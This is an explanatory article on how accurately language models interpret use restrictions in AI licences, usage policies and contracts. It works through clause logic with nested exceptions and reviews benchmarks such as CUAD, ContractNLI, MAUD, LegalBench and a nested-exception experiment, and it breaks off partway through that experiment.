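# How reliably language models interpret use restrictions and contractual obligations

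## What a use restriction says, and what counts as reading it correctly

A use restriction is a term that forbids or limits certain uses of a product, a dataset or an AI system. Database publishers and software companies put such terms in their licences. AI developers now write them too, mostly to prevent uses such as weapons design, covert surveillance and fraud, and sometimes to stop rivals from training on their models' output. A user who breaks one can lose access to the service or, where the term is part of a contract, face a legal claim.

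People also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise long agreements, find clauses in them, ask whether a planned use is allowed, and draft new wording. Reliability matters most for clauses with exceptions, where a few words at the end of a sentence can reverse the answer. It is hard to measure because someone must first decide what each clause means, and careful human readers do not always agree.

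### Where the terms appear

AI use restrictions appear in three main places. One is the licence for an open model. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters, so the licence is most of the control the developer keeps. For example, the licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, released in July 2026, requires larger businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use Kimi K3 commercially. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for the previous model, Kimi K2, added only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name.

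Usage policies are the rules an AI provider publishes for everyone who uses its service. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "facial recognition databases without data subject consent". A provider and a single customer can also negotiate their own contract. Under the contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US nationals and other US persons. A negotiated contract can depart from the public policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, reserves the company's right to tailor restrictions for certain government customers.

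Several of these documents can apply to one piece of software. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, traced 12,180 code repositories to the 3,988 models and 708 datasets behind them. They found at least one conflict in 52 per cent of the resulting chains, meaning a licence that grants something that a licence further up the chain withholds.

### The parts of a clause

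Suppose a contract for an image-analysis service contains this invented clause:

> Customer must not use the Service to identify people from images, except to verify a user who has consented, unless that user is under 18.

"Must not" marks a prohibition. An obligation ("must") is something a party has to do, and a permission ("may") is something it is free to do. Wang and colleagues code every licence term as one of these three, using the labels *cannot*, *must* and *can*. The words from "except" onwards are an exception to the rule, and the words from "unless" onwards are an exception to that exception. "Customer" and "Service" are capitalised because they are defined terms, whose meaning the contract gives elsewhere. If the definition of "Customer" includes subsidiaries, the clause binds them as well.

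The Kimi K3 licence contains most of the remaining parts in a few lines. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data, and excludes products that only embed a model in a particular feature. The condition, a fact that must hold before the rule applies, is that the licensee or an affiliate runs such a business and together they take in more than 20 million US dollars over any twelve consecutive months. Meeting this condition triggers an obligation to sign a separate agreement. Two sections later, an exception for internal use works by cross-reference, lifting "the requirements set forth in Sections 2 and 3".

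For example, a company with 50 million dollars in yearly revenue might host models for other firms but use Kimi K3 only to summarise its own staff meetings. It seems to need Moonshot's agreement if one reads only Section 2, but it does not under Section 4, because nothing reaches a third party. Section 3's threshold is easy to confuse with Section 2's. It is also 20 million dollars, but it applies to monthly revenue from a single product or service, and crossing it triggers only a duty to display the name "Kimi K3".

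Some cross-references lead outside the document. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* obliges users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, so a reader needs both documents to know the restrictions. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids inferring private information about people, including their identity, "unless you have obtained the right to do so in accordance with applicable law". A reader needs the relevant jurisdiction's privacy law to apply that exception.

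Phrases such as "subject to" and "notwithstanding" determine which of two conflicting clauses takes priority. Suppose the image clause is clause 4 and clause 9 reads "Customer may use the Service for any lawful purpose". Opening clause 9 with "Subject to clause 4" preserves the ban on identifying people, while opening it with "Notwithstanding clause 4" overrides the ban. The two openings look alike and take the same place in the sentence, and a reader who confuses them will reverse the clauses' priority. In OpenAI's policy, the statement of support for national security uses begins "Subject to the requirements described above", so the earlier requirement for OpenAI's review and approval still applies.

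### The clause as a formula

Let *I* stand for "the use identifies people from images", *C* for "its purpose is to verify a user who has consented", and *M* for "that user is under 18". The invented clause then becomes:

prohibited = *I* and not (*C* and not *M*)

The inner bracket shows what the exception actually covers, which is a consenting user who is not a minor. Anything else that identifies people from images is banned.

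| Person in the image | I | C | M | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | true | false | makes no difference | prohibited |
| A consenting adult user | true | true | false | not prohibited |
| A consenting child user | true | true | true | prohibited |

If a hurried summary omits the last six words, the formula becomes "*I* and not *C*". The results for the stranger and the adult stay the same, but the child's case changes from prohibited to not prohibited. A test that asks only about strangers and adults would score this misreading as fully correct.

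"Not prohibited" is the careful wording. The exception lifts this one ban and does nothing about other clauses, or about data protection law.

Real clauses go deeper. Samberg and Zimmerman, in *Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, offer model wording for university libraries that license journals and databases. One of their optional restrictions bars outside generative AI tools unless the tool runs in a closed environment and nobody has trained it on the licensed material, unless, again, three further requirements hold: only the library and its users do the training, nobody outside receives the trained tool, and no licensed material reaches a third party. Write *G* for an outside generative tool, *L* for the closed environment, *T* for training on the material, *S* for training by the library and its users only, *R* for release of the trained tool and *X* for sharing the material. Then:

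prohibited = *G* and not (*L* and (not *T* or (*S* and not *R* and not *X*)))

The answer depends on six yes-or-no facts, compared with three for the image clause. Samberg and Zimmerman also write their basic AI term in two ways, as a restriction ("may not ... to the extent") and as a permission ("may ... except to the extent"). The two versions have nearly the same practical effect, so a reader who sorts clauses by whether they contain "may not" will put equivalent terms in different categories.

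### Vague, ambiguous and silent text

The formula treats *I*, *C* and *M* as either true or false. That is about right for *M*, since "under 18" has a sharp boundary, but "identify" does not. Matching a face to a name is clearly identifying someone, and counting the people in a room clearly is not. A shop camera that recognises a returning visitor whose name nobody knows is a borderline case. Such cases make the word vague, and reading the sentence more closely will not resolve them.

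Ambiguity is a different defect, in which the text has two or more distinct readings. In the invented clause, "unless that user is under 18" most naturally applies to the exception, but grammatically it can also apply to the whole prohibition. The prohibition then becomes "*I* and not *C* and not *M*", under which the customer may identify children. The clause's evident purpose counts against this reading, but a reader has to consider that purpose to rule it out.

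Anthropic's policy raises a similar question. It bans tracking a person without that person's consent, then says that the section does not prohibit tracking people "have agreed to". The next sentence also exempts aggregated analysis, content moderation and some other activities, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". If "these activities" includes the agreed tracking in the previous sentence, the section prohibits tracking for those purposes even with consent. Otherwise, that section does not prohibit it when the person has consented.

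A text is silent on a point when it does not address it. The invented clause is silent on identifying people by voice. The formula returns "not prohibited" because *I* is false, but that result applies only to the clause, not to the whole contract. Voice identification is allowed if another clause allows any lawful use, but probably not if the contract lists the authorised uses and leaves it out. So "yes, that's allowed" and "no, that's forbidden" are both wrong as accounts of the clause, even if one of them is right for the whole agreement. When a text is silent, the default can also be that a use is not allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a missing licence as a source of conflict. In 25.6 per cent of the conflicts they found between models and datasets, a model under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence depends on a dataset with no licence.

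Drafters sometimes fill a gap in a policy later, outside the policy itself. Meta's Llama 4 policy withholds rights in its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. It has an exception for end users of products that contain the models, but no line about employees. In a published answer, Meta says that someone who lives in the EU and works for a firm based elsewhere may use the models for the firm's work but not for their own purposes.

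In November 2025, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). They listed each clause of Anthropic's terms, the most comprehensive set, and checked the other four against the list. Only four of their fifteen broad categories appear in all five sets: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety and abuse of the platform. They found that the terms were often highly specific yet vague or contradictory, so researchers have to guess what the company meant. For instance, psychologists often deceive the participants in an experiment, but Anthropic's terms banned deceptive techniques that impair decision-making, so it is unclear whether a chatbot study may deceive its participants. For Google, the team had trouble establishing which of several overlapping documents applied.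 They also contrast OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition with the launch of ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

That last pair is more a tension than a contradiction, since a product can inform people about health without diagnosing them. The judgement of vagueness also depends on few readers, as the paper credits the formal analysis to Davidson alone. The comparison leaves Google blank under both privacy and surveillance, although the text reports a Google clause on monitoring people without consent. Still, such a slip by a specialist working slowly is some evidence of the vagueness.

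Davidson and colleagues add that providers update their terms at irregular intervals. OpenAI's changelog supports this, with fourteen entries since February 2021 and gaps of two weeks to just over a year. The OpenAI rule they quoted required approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". The version in force since November 2026 adds law enforcement to that list. Any test set whose answers come from the older text is now partly out of date.

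### Four tasks

"Reading a contract" covers at least four tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Extraction means finding the passages on a given subject, such as every clause on biometric data in a ninety-page agreement. Summary means restating a passage briefly. "You may only identify people from photos with their consent" is a fluent summary of the invented clause, but it leaves out what the clause says about the child.

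Application means deciding what the clause implies for particular facts. Suppose a sports club wants its members to enter by face scan. Some members are fifteen, and all have agreed. The club may scan the adults but not the fifteen-year-olds, and reaching that answer requires the whole formula. Drafting means turning an intention into a text. A good drafter might avoid the nested exceptions and write: "Customer may verify a user's identity from images if the user is 18 or over and has consented. Customer must not otherwise use the Service to identify people from images." This version gives the same three results as the table and has no "unless" that a reader could attach in the wrong place.

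The jobs also depend on each other. A model that answers questions about a long contract usually has to find the relevant clause first. If it retrieves a ban but misses an exception four pages later, its answer will be wrong even if it reasons correctly from the text it found.

### Five ways to fix the right answer

Each study needs a ground truth, the set of answers it treats as correct. The most common method is annotation, in which lawyers or trained students read the documents and mark the answers. This suits extraction well and captures the messiness of real contracts, but annotators miss things and disagree. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually clear figures on this. Four annotators, working in pairs, read the terms of six AI services with a list of 59 questions. They were told to record only factual statements and avoid interpretation. Across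 the six services, the paired readings differed in 86 places, or about one answer in four if each difference concerns one question. In roughly two thirds of these, only one reader had reported anything, either because the other had missed it or because the first had wrongly thought it relevant. The number of differences ranged from two for Mistral's Le Chat to 24 for Microsoft's Copilot. A colleague with experience of legal terms then took each pair through the differences until they agreed. The final answers are probably good, but a different adjudicator might have settled some of them differently.

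With formal logic, no human reader has to decide the correct answer. A researcher writes the rule as a formula, generates a clause and a set of facts from it, and computes the verdict. This leaves no room for dispute about the consenting child, and the researcher can add a third or fourth layer of exceptions to see where a model breaks down. But every term has to be either true or false, so the method can't test whether a model knows if ticking a box at registration counts as consent, which is the kind of question lawyers spend much of their time on.

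Another approach uses signed contracts. The researcher hides a term and asks the model to supply it, or to choose between the real wording and an alternative. This is one of the few ways to test how well a model judges what a contract leaves unsaid, because the parties' own choice serves as the answer. But that choice is not always sensible or usual, so a model may propose a good term and still score zero. If the contract was public, the model may also have seen it in training.

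Surveys are useful for interpreting vague words. Courts often start from a term's ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers would understand it, and researchers can ask several hundred people whether recognising the unnamed shop visitor counts as "identifying" them. If 70 per cent say yes, the correct answer is arguably that split, and a model that is certain either way is wrong. However, survey answers depend on how the question is phrased, and two companies in the same trade may use a word in a sense the public doesn't know.

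Court rulings have an authority that the other methods lack because they bind the parties, but there are few of them, and they come from disputes hard enough that neither side gave in. Judges sometimes hear evidence about the negotiations that isn't in the contract, and a model that sees only the contract then faces a harder question. As with published contracts, famous rulings may also have been in the model's training data.

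### The scores

Suppose a set of contracts contains 20 clauses that restrict AI use. A model flags 25 clauses, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged clauses that do restrict AI use, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the restrictive clauses that it flagged, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

Another model flags only 16 clauses and gets 12 right. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 again 0.67. But it misses eight restrictions, compared with five for the previous model, and for someone checking what a contract forbids, a missed restriction is usually worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 87 per cent for their own conflict detector, against 76 per cent for the best earlier tool. This is real progress, but F1 alone does not show whether the remaining errors are missed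 conflicts or false alarms.

Two annotators who label clauses at random will often agree, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Say two annotators each mark 20 of 100 clauses as restrictions, and they give the same label to 84 clauses. By chance they would both say "restriction" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "no restriction" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), or 68 per cent in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, so 84 per cent agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

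Scores for extracted passages can be high despite errors that matter for use restrictions. The invented clause has 25 words. A model that returns the first 19 and leaves out "unless that user is under 18" has a word-level precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.76, for an F1 of 0.86.

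## Benchmarks of annotated contracts and licences

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), the dataset behind many later tests of clause extraction, counts a passage as found when the model's answer and the labelled answer have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5. This is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. A model that returned the image clause without its last six words would still get full credit, because 18 of the clause's 23 distinct words would remain, giving a similarity of 0.78.

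### Finding clauses in commercial contracts

The Atticus Project, a non-profit group of legal experts, built CUAD from 510 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The contracts are of 25 types, including franchise, licence and joint-venture agreements. For each contract, a model has to return the passages relevant to each of 41 categories, or nothing if there are none. The categories include basic facts, such as the governing law and the renewal term, and terms that can hurt a buyer, such as non-compete clauses and uncapped liability.

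Hendrycks and colleagues had law students label the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, following more than a hundred pages of rules. The students read each contract, searched it again by keyword and reviewed the results category by category, and experienced lawyers then checked their work. The group also ran commercial review software over the contracts and looked at every clause that the software had found and the people had not, repeating this until nearly all of the software's additions were wrong. This produced 13,101 labelled passages, which the group values at more than two million dollars at lawyers' rates.

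The models tested in 2021 did poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues adjusted each model until it caught 80 per cent of the labelled passages, then measured its precision. BERT, a model from 2018, reached 8.2 per cent, or about eleven wrong passages for every right one. DeBERTa, the best model in the study, reached 44 per cent, or slightly more than one wrong passage for every right one. When DeBERTa was adjusted to catch 90 per cent, its precision fell to 17.8 per cent. Results also varied by category, from almost perfect to about 20 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall.

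CUAD has no category for limits on how a customer may use a product. The closest categories cover non-compete, exclusivity and customer non-solicitation clauses. Another covers clauses that raise the fee or require consent once use passes a threshold, similar to the revenue threshold in the Kimi K3 licence. One category covers exceptions, but only to the three competitive restrictions. A model therefore identifies a ban and its exception in answers to separate questions, and no reported score measures whether it found both.

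*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, leaves out CUAD, partly because all models scored very low on it and partly because its labels are inconsistent. In the "Parties" category, for example, some labels contain only a company's name and others include the whole phrase around it. Hendrycks and colleagues had already loosened their matching rule for that category.

### The same contracts, four years later

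*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025, four proprietary and fifteen open, on CUAD's test set of 4,128 questions about 102 contracts. For each question, the model received the whole contract, up to about 300,000 characters long. It had to act as a junior legal assistant and copy out the relevant sentences, or answer "no related clause", which was correct for 70 per cent of the questions.

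Liu and colleagues' scoring is much stricter than CUAD's. An answer counts as correct only if it covers the labelled passage completely, so leaving out "unless that user is under 18" would count as a miss, but so would leaving out a harmless phrase. Besides F1, they report F2, which gives more weight to recall and equals 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The precision and recall below are calculated from the reported F1 and F2, assuming that the team pooled all questions before scoring.

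| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Existing clauses wrongly reported as absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B (thinking) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.0% |

The rates in the last column must be percentages of the questions that have a clause to find. Only 30 per cent of all questions have one, so the 30.6 per cent rate for one compressed version of Qwen3 8B would be too high if it were a percentage of all questions.

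GPT-4.1 quoted about 69 per cent of the clauses in full and wrongly reported 7 per cent as absent. For the remaining 24 per cent or so, it returned some text but left out part or all of the right passage. These incomplete or misplaced quotations were more common than false reports of absence, and a reviewer might find them harder to catch because the model still appears to have found the clause.

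A low rate of false absences can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues call Gemma's rate of zero impressive for a small model, but judging by its precision, it quoted something for about 85 per cent of the questions where the contract had no relevant clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for about half of them, and GPT-4.1 for about a fifth. A model asked whether a contract restricts a certain use may therefore quote an irrelevant passage when the contract does not mention that use.

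Performance also depended heavily on the category. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 on governing law and the names of the parties, but both it and Gemma 3 12B scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to rare and long clauses. The scoring method probably contributes, since a model has more chances to omit a phrase from a longer passage. With 102 contracts, a rare category may have only a handful of clauses, so its score is uncertain. Still, unusual clauses are often the ones a reader most needs to find. Most restrictions on AI use are also newer than these contracts.

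Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models are approaching the level of junior legal assistants, but the study did not test any assistants. They also found that step-by-step reasoning usually lowered the F1 of small open models but made their quotations more concise. This is weak evidence about current large models, nearly all of which reason this way.

### Supported, contradicted or not mentioned

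*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests interpretation as well as extraction. It contains 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which at least one party promises to keep the other's information confidential, and applies the same 17 statements to each. For each statement, a model has to decide whether the agreement entails it, contradicts it or does not mention it, and point to the evidence.

One of the statements is a use restriction, that the recipient may use confidential information only for the purposes stated in the agreement. Another is that the recipient may share some of the information with third parties such as consultants.

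Paralegals reviewed the statements, but a computational linguist chose the labels with help from two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This process is probably adequate for a statement such as "the recipient may make copies". When the answer depends on how two clauses interact, a lawyer might have chosen a different label.

The best model in 2021 was a version of DeBERTa also trained on CUAD. It chose the right answer 89 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always picking the most common answer to each statement. But its F1 was 0.86 for entailed statements and only 0.41 for contradicted ones, which are much rarer. Contract reviewers are often looking for contradictions, because these are places where the contract's terms are the opposite of what the client expects.

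Koreeda and Manning also tested how much of the models' difficulty came from finding the right text. They gave models the correct passages and asked only whether these entailed or contradicted the statement. F1 on contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.66 for the smaller of two BERT models and from 0.49 to 0.62 for the larger. Better search would have helped, but the models still got many contradictions wrong when given the correct passages.

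Exceptions were a particular weakness. A typical agreement forbids disclosure to "any person" and then exempts employees, so the first half of the sentence gives the wrong answer about employees. This happened within a single passage in 12 per cent of the pairs of contract and statement. In 7 per cent, the rule and its exception were in separate passages, sometimes pages apart. The two researchers then compared cases in which the correct answer was the usual one for that statement with cases in which it was not:

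| | Accuracy when the usual answer is correct | Accuracy when the unusual answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No exception in the same passage | 91% | 77% |
| Exception in the same passage | 92% | 40% |
| No exception elsewhere in the contract | 98% | 72% |
| Exception elsewhere in the contract | 90% | 0% |

The second column suggests that the model often gave the answer it had seen most often in training, whatever the exception said, even though exceptions seem to do little harm in the first column. But the analysis used only 61 contracts, and unusual answers were rare, so the 40 per cent and the 0 per cent probably each rest on fewer than ten cases. CLAUSE, a later benchmark, instead alters the CUAD and ContractNLI texts.

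Definitions seemed to cause less trouble. If a contract allows access for "Representatives" and defines them to include outside advisers, a reader needs both passages to see that sharing with third parties is allowed. Accuracy was 93 per cent on such cases and 91 per cent on cases without a definition. But the usual answer was correct in every case with a definition, so the comparison cannot show whether the model used the definition.

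*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) covers merger agreements. Its questions come from the American Bar Association's 2021 study of takeovers of listed companies, which records how lawyers settle the main negotiated points. The dataset has more than 39,000 examples and 47,000 expert annotations. The paper's early models did well above chance on most questions but had a lot of room for improvement on many of them.

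MAUD's questions need closer reading than CUAD's. One concerns the definition of "Material Adverse Effect", the kind of damage to the target company that can let a buyer withdraw. The definition usually has exceptions, and the question is whether they also cover damage to the company's ability to complete the deal. The reader has to work out what the exceptions apply to, as with "unless that user is under 18".

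### Contract tasks in LegalBench, and scores from 2026

These three datasets also supply more than half of the 162 legal tasks in LegalBench, with 38 from CUAD, 34 from MAUD and 14 from ContractNLI. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) assembled the benchmark from 36 sources and tested 20 models on it. Legal professionals contributed many of the tasks, choosing ones they considered useful or interesting.

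LegalBench splits the contracts in these datasets into excerpts to fit short prompts. In a CUAD task, a model sees one clause and answers yes or no to a question such as whether the clause grants a licence to the licensee and its affiliates. The clauses where the answer is no come from other categories, so many are probably easy to reject. A harder test would include clauses that almost qualify, such as a licence to the licensee alone. In the ContractNLI tasks, the model decides whether an excerpt supports a statement. Excerpts that contradict the statement and excerpts that don't address it get the same answer, "unsupported", although the original dataset labels them differently.

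When a benchmark tests a clause in isolation, the model doesn't see other clauses that may override it. If clause 4 bans identifying people and clause 9 begins "Notwithstanding clause 4", a model that sees only clause 4 can give an answer that is correct on the test but wrong for a customer relying on the full contract.

The most recent scores, from August 2026, are in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a model that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, trained from the open model Qwen3.5. It compares this model with leading models on LegalBench and on an average of six tests of contract understanding. Four of the six consist of short questions about CUAD clauses, merger agreements and privacy policies. Another presents an insurance policy and a claim, and the last, ContractScrub, is a proofreading task on whole contracts.

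| Model | Average of six contract tests | ContractScrub | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 77.2 | not reported | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.9 | 59.6 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.9 | 65.4 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 81.8 |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 71.0 | 56.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.6 | 51.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 68.4 | 40.9 | 78.8 |

The contract average combines different measures, including accuracy, recall and macro F1, so a score of 75 does not mean that a model interprets three in four clauses correctly. Chen and colleagues use macro F1 for the CUAD questions because most of the answers are "no". If 90 of 100 answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90 per cent. Its F1 is 0.95 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro F1, the average of the two, is only 0.47.

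LegalBench no longer separates models very well. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, scores 83.1, higher than Claude Opus 4.8. ContractScrub separates them better. Nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice took 44 CUAD contracts, marked the existing drafting errors and inserted more. A model has to list the errors in a whole contract, such as an undefined capitalised term or a cross-reference to the wrong clause. The score is the average share of errors found across nine categories, and the best in the table is GPT-5.4's 65.4. These errors are simpler than misreading an exception, but applying a use restriction also requires following its definitions and cross-references.

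Almost all of Thomson's improvement on the contract tests also comes from ContractScrub. If the six tests count equally, Thomson and the Qwen model it started from both average about 73.9 on the other five. The extra training, which was partly on legal material, seems to have improved results little on the older annotated datasets.

Chen and colleagues say they wrote their own tests because public ones miss much of the high-stakes work that professionals do, such as drafting a document under a practitioner's constraints, and become less useful over time. Questions and answers from public tests can end up in the training data of later models, and small differences between scores become less meaningful as scores approach the maximum. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in both arguments, but the risk that models have trained on the answers clearly applies to CUAD. Its contracts come from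 public filings, and its labels have been online since 2021, so a high score from a 2026 model may partly reflect memorization.

Very few of these tasks involve applying a clause to facts. The insurance test is the main exception. In one example, the policy covers losses from injuries that occur under regular working conditions, and the claim comes from a repair technician who fell off a ladder. The possible answers are yes, no and ambiguous, and the ground truth comes from votes by ordinary people. But the test has only 138 items, and averaging it with the other five tests hides its result.

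### Sixteen AI licences

The February 2026 licence study by Wang and colleagues is the closest of these to AI use restrictions. They traced licence conflicts between code, models and datasets, and tested how accurately language models extract licence terms. For 16 AI-specific licences, they labelled 23 terms, such as distribution and commercial use, as *can*, *cannot* or *must*, and recorded the sentences that justified each label. Two of the authors, both software researchers, labelled the licences independently with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements. For comparison, they used 124 ordinary open-source licences with existing labels from TLDRLegal, a website that summarises licences.

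Their tool, LiAgent, runs a language model in two steps. The first prompt contains the whole licence and definitions of the 23 terms, and the model returns a label and supporting sentence for each term it finds. If different sentences give the same term conflicting labels, a second prompt tells the model to check the licence again and choose one. This second step can run up to three times.

On the AI licences, the four versions of LiAgent had F1 scores of 84 to 89 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, and GPT-4o reached 87 per cent, with a precision of 93 per cent and a recall of 82 per cent. The best earlier tool, LiDetector, scored 81 per cent, so the language models' advantage was smaller here than on open-source licences. The set has at most 368 labels (16 times 23), so the ranking of the four models is uncertain. GPT-4o's lower recall is more informative than the ranking, because it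 means that the model missed or mislabelled nearly a fifth of the terms in the ground truth, although it was usually right about the terms it reported.

A model might recite the terms of a famous licence such as Llama 2's from its training data without reading the text. To check for this, Wang and colleagues made 176 altered versions of the AI licences. In each, they changed one label, for example from *can* to *cannot*, and rewrote every sentence on that term to match. LiAgent's scores changed by at most one percentage point, to between 83 and 88 per cent.

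This test is weak because the altered versions leave all the other terms unchanged. A model that ignored every change would get only about one more label wrong per licence, which would lower F1 by roughly four points if a licence has labels for all 23 terms, and by more if it has fewer. The drop was smaller than this, so the models probably detected most of the changes. Accuracy on the changed label alone would have been a more direct measure.

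Giving each term only one label is a more serious limitation. A licence may allow commercial use but forbid it above a revenue threshold. Each label is then correct for some users, but LiAgent treats the two as a conflict and has to pick one. It would have this problem with the Kimi K3 licence, which sets revenue thresholds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 23 terms and three labels may not capture more nuanced clauses in AI licences. For instance, a ban on covert surveillance does not clearly fit under distribution or commercial use.

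Following LiDetector, the study treats a right that a licence does not mention as *cannot* and an unmentioned obligation as *can*. For example, if a licence does not mention commercial use, the study assumes that it is forbidden, and if a licence does not mention giving credit, the study assumes that credit is optional. The first default follows copyright law, under which a user generally needs permission to copy or distribute a work. This default is reasonable for licences but would be wrong for a contract that allows any lawful use and then lists the exceptions.

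The finding that 52 per cent of chains contain a conflict depends partly on the defaults the study applies when a licence is missing or doesn't mention a term. The study flags a conflict when a licence is more permissive than the one it depends on. Apache-2.0 expressly grants patent rights, while the MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so the default treats the MIT licence as banning their use. That probably explains why the study counts an Apache-licensed model built on an MIT-licensed one as a conflict. This pair makes up 14.3 per cent of the conflicts between models and their base models. When code with no licence uses an Apache-licensed model, the default for obligations treats the code as imposing none of Apache's duties on users, and the study again counts a conflict. This combination accounts for 23.5 per cent of the conflicts between code and models.

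Wang and colleagues also reported 60 conflicts to developers, choosing popular projects and problems that the developers could fix. Developers confirmed 11, denied nine and did not answer the other 40 reports. They had fixed eight of the confirmed conflicts by the time of writing. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences, including Llama 2's. Several arose in software projects under the MIT licence that used a model whose licence restricts how people may use it.

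Only 20 developers answered, and the 55 per cent agreement rate among them is not a precision score, because those who answered may differ from those who did not, and a developer who denies a conflict may be wrong about the licence. The F1 scores measure only whether LiAgent labelled the terms correctly, and correct labels can still produce a false conflict if the rule for terms a licence does not mention is unsuitable for that licence.

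## Controlled experiments on conditions, exceptions and silence

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave language models two requirements from the British Nationality Act 1981 and the facts about an applicant, then checked whether the models reached the right verdict. The researchers also ran the test with two invented documents whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. Annotated contracts contain few such cases, and ContractNLI's figures on exceptions probably rested on fewer than ten of the hardest ones. An experimenter can write as many as the test needs and calculate each answer from a formula.

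### Four documents and 225 cases

An applicant can meet the Act's requirement for knowledge of life in the UK by passing a test, by being under 18 or at least 65, or through a medical or discretionary exemption. The English-language requirement has more routes and more facts to combine. Neither requirement has a long chain of exceptions. The long chains are in the two invented documents, a "Spacecraft Crew Certification Act" with three levels of exceptions and an insurance policy for building projects with five. These two documents supply 126 of the 225 cases, and the other 99 test the models without deeply nested exceptions.

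Each model received the full text and the facts as a list of labelled values, such as an age and a number of flight hours. It had to say whether the applicant was eligible and give its reasoning. Simpson and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the majority answer. They ran the first round in March 2026, then repeated part of the test in April and added Claude Opus 4.7. They tested GPT-4.1 mini only on the insurance cases. Where a cell below has two figures, they are the March and April scores.

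| Model | Life in the UK (one level) | English language (two levels) | Spacecraft (three levels) | Insurance (five levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.6%, 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 100% (April) | 100% (April) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 89.7%, 98.5% | 100% (April) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 91.2%, 88.2% | 97.3% (April) |
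| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 97.7% | 75.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5 nano | not tested | 48.8% | 45.8% (shorter test) | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 79.3%, 87.8% |

Accuracy fell from two levels to three but did not keep falling as levels were added. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 spacecraft cases right and every insurance case, although the insurance chain is longer, so the number of levels cannot fully explain the drop. The team also wrote 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models went wrong, which makes that document harder than its three levels alone would.

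A comparison within one document is better evidence. In March, GPT-4.1 mini got 46 of the 58 insurance cases right. It got only 5 of the 11 that the team had tagged as exception chains, compared with 41 of the other 47. GPT-5.3, which was tested only on the 11 exception chains, got 7 right, and GPT-5.4 got 10. Nested exceptions seem to be harder, and the cheaper models had much more trouble with them.

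The paper's title refers to confidence, but the team measured consistency and never asked the models how sure they were. Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft cases in March, and when the team ran each case ten times, all 70 answers were wrong. Asking the model again or taking a majority vote would not have exposed the error.

### The pilot aged 59

Simpson and colleagues name two kinds of failure. In *exemption anchoring*, the model finds that the applicant fails the main requirement and gives too little weight to the other routes. In *exception chain collapse*, it fails to track how the exceptions modify one another. The case that models failed most often seems to involve both.

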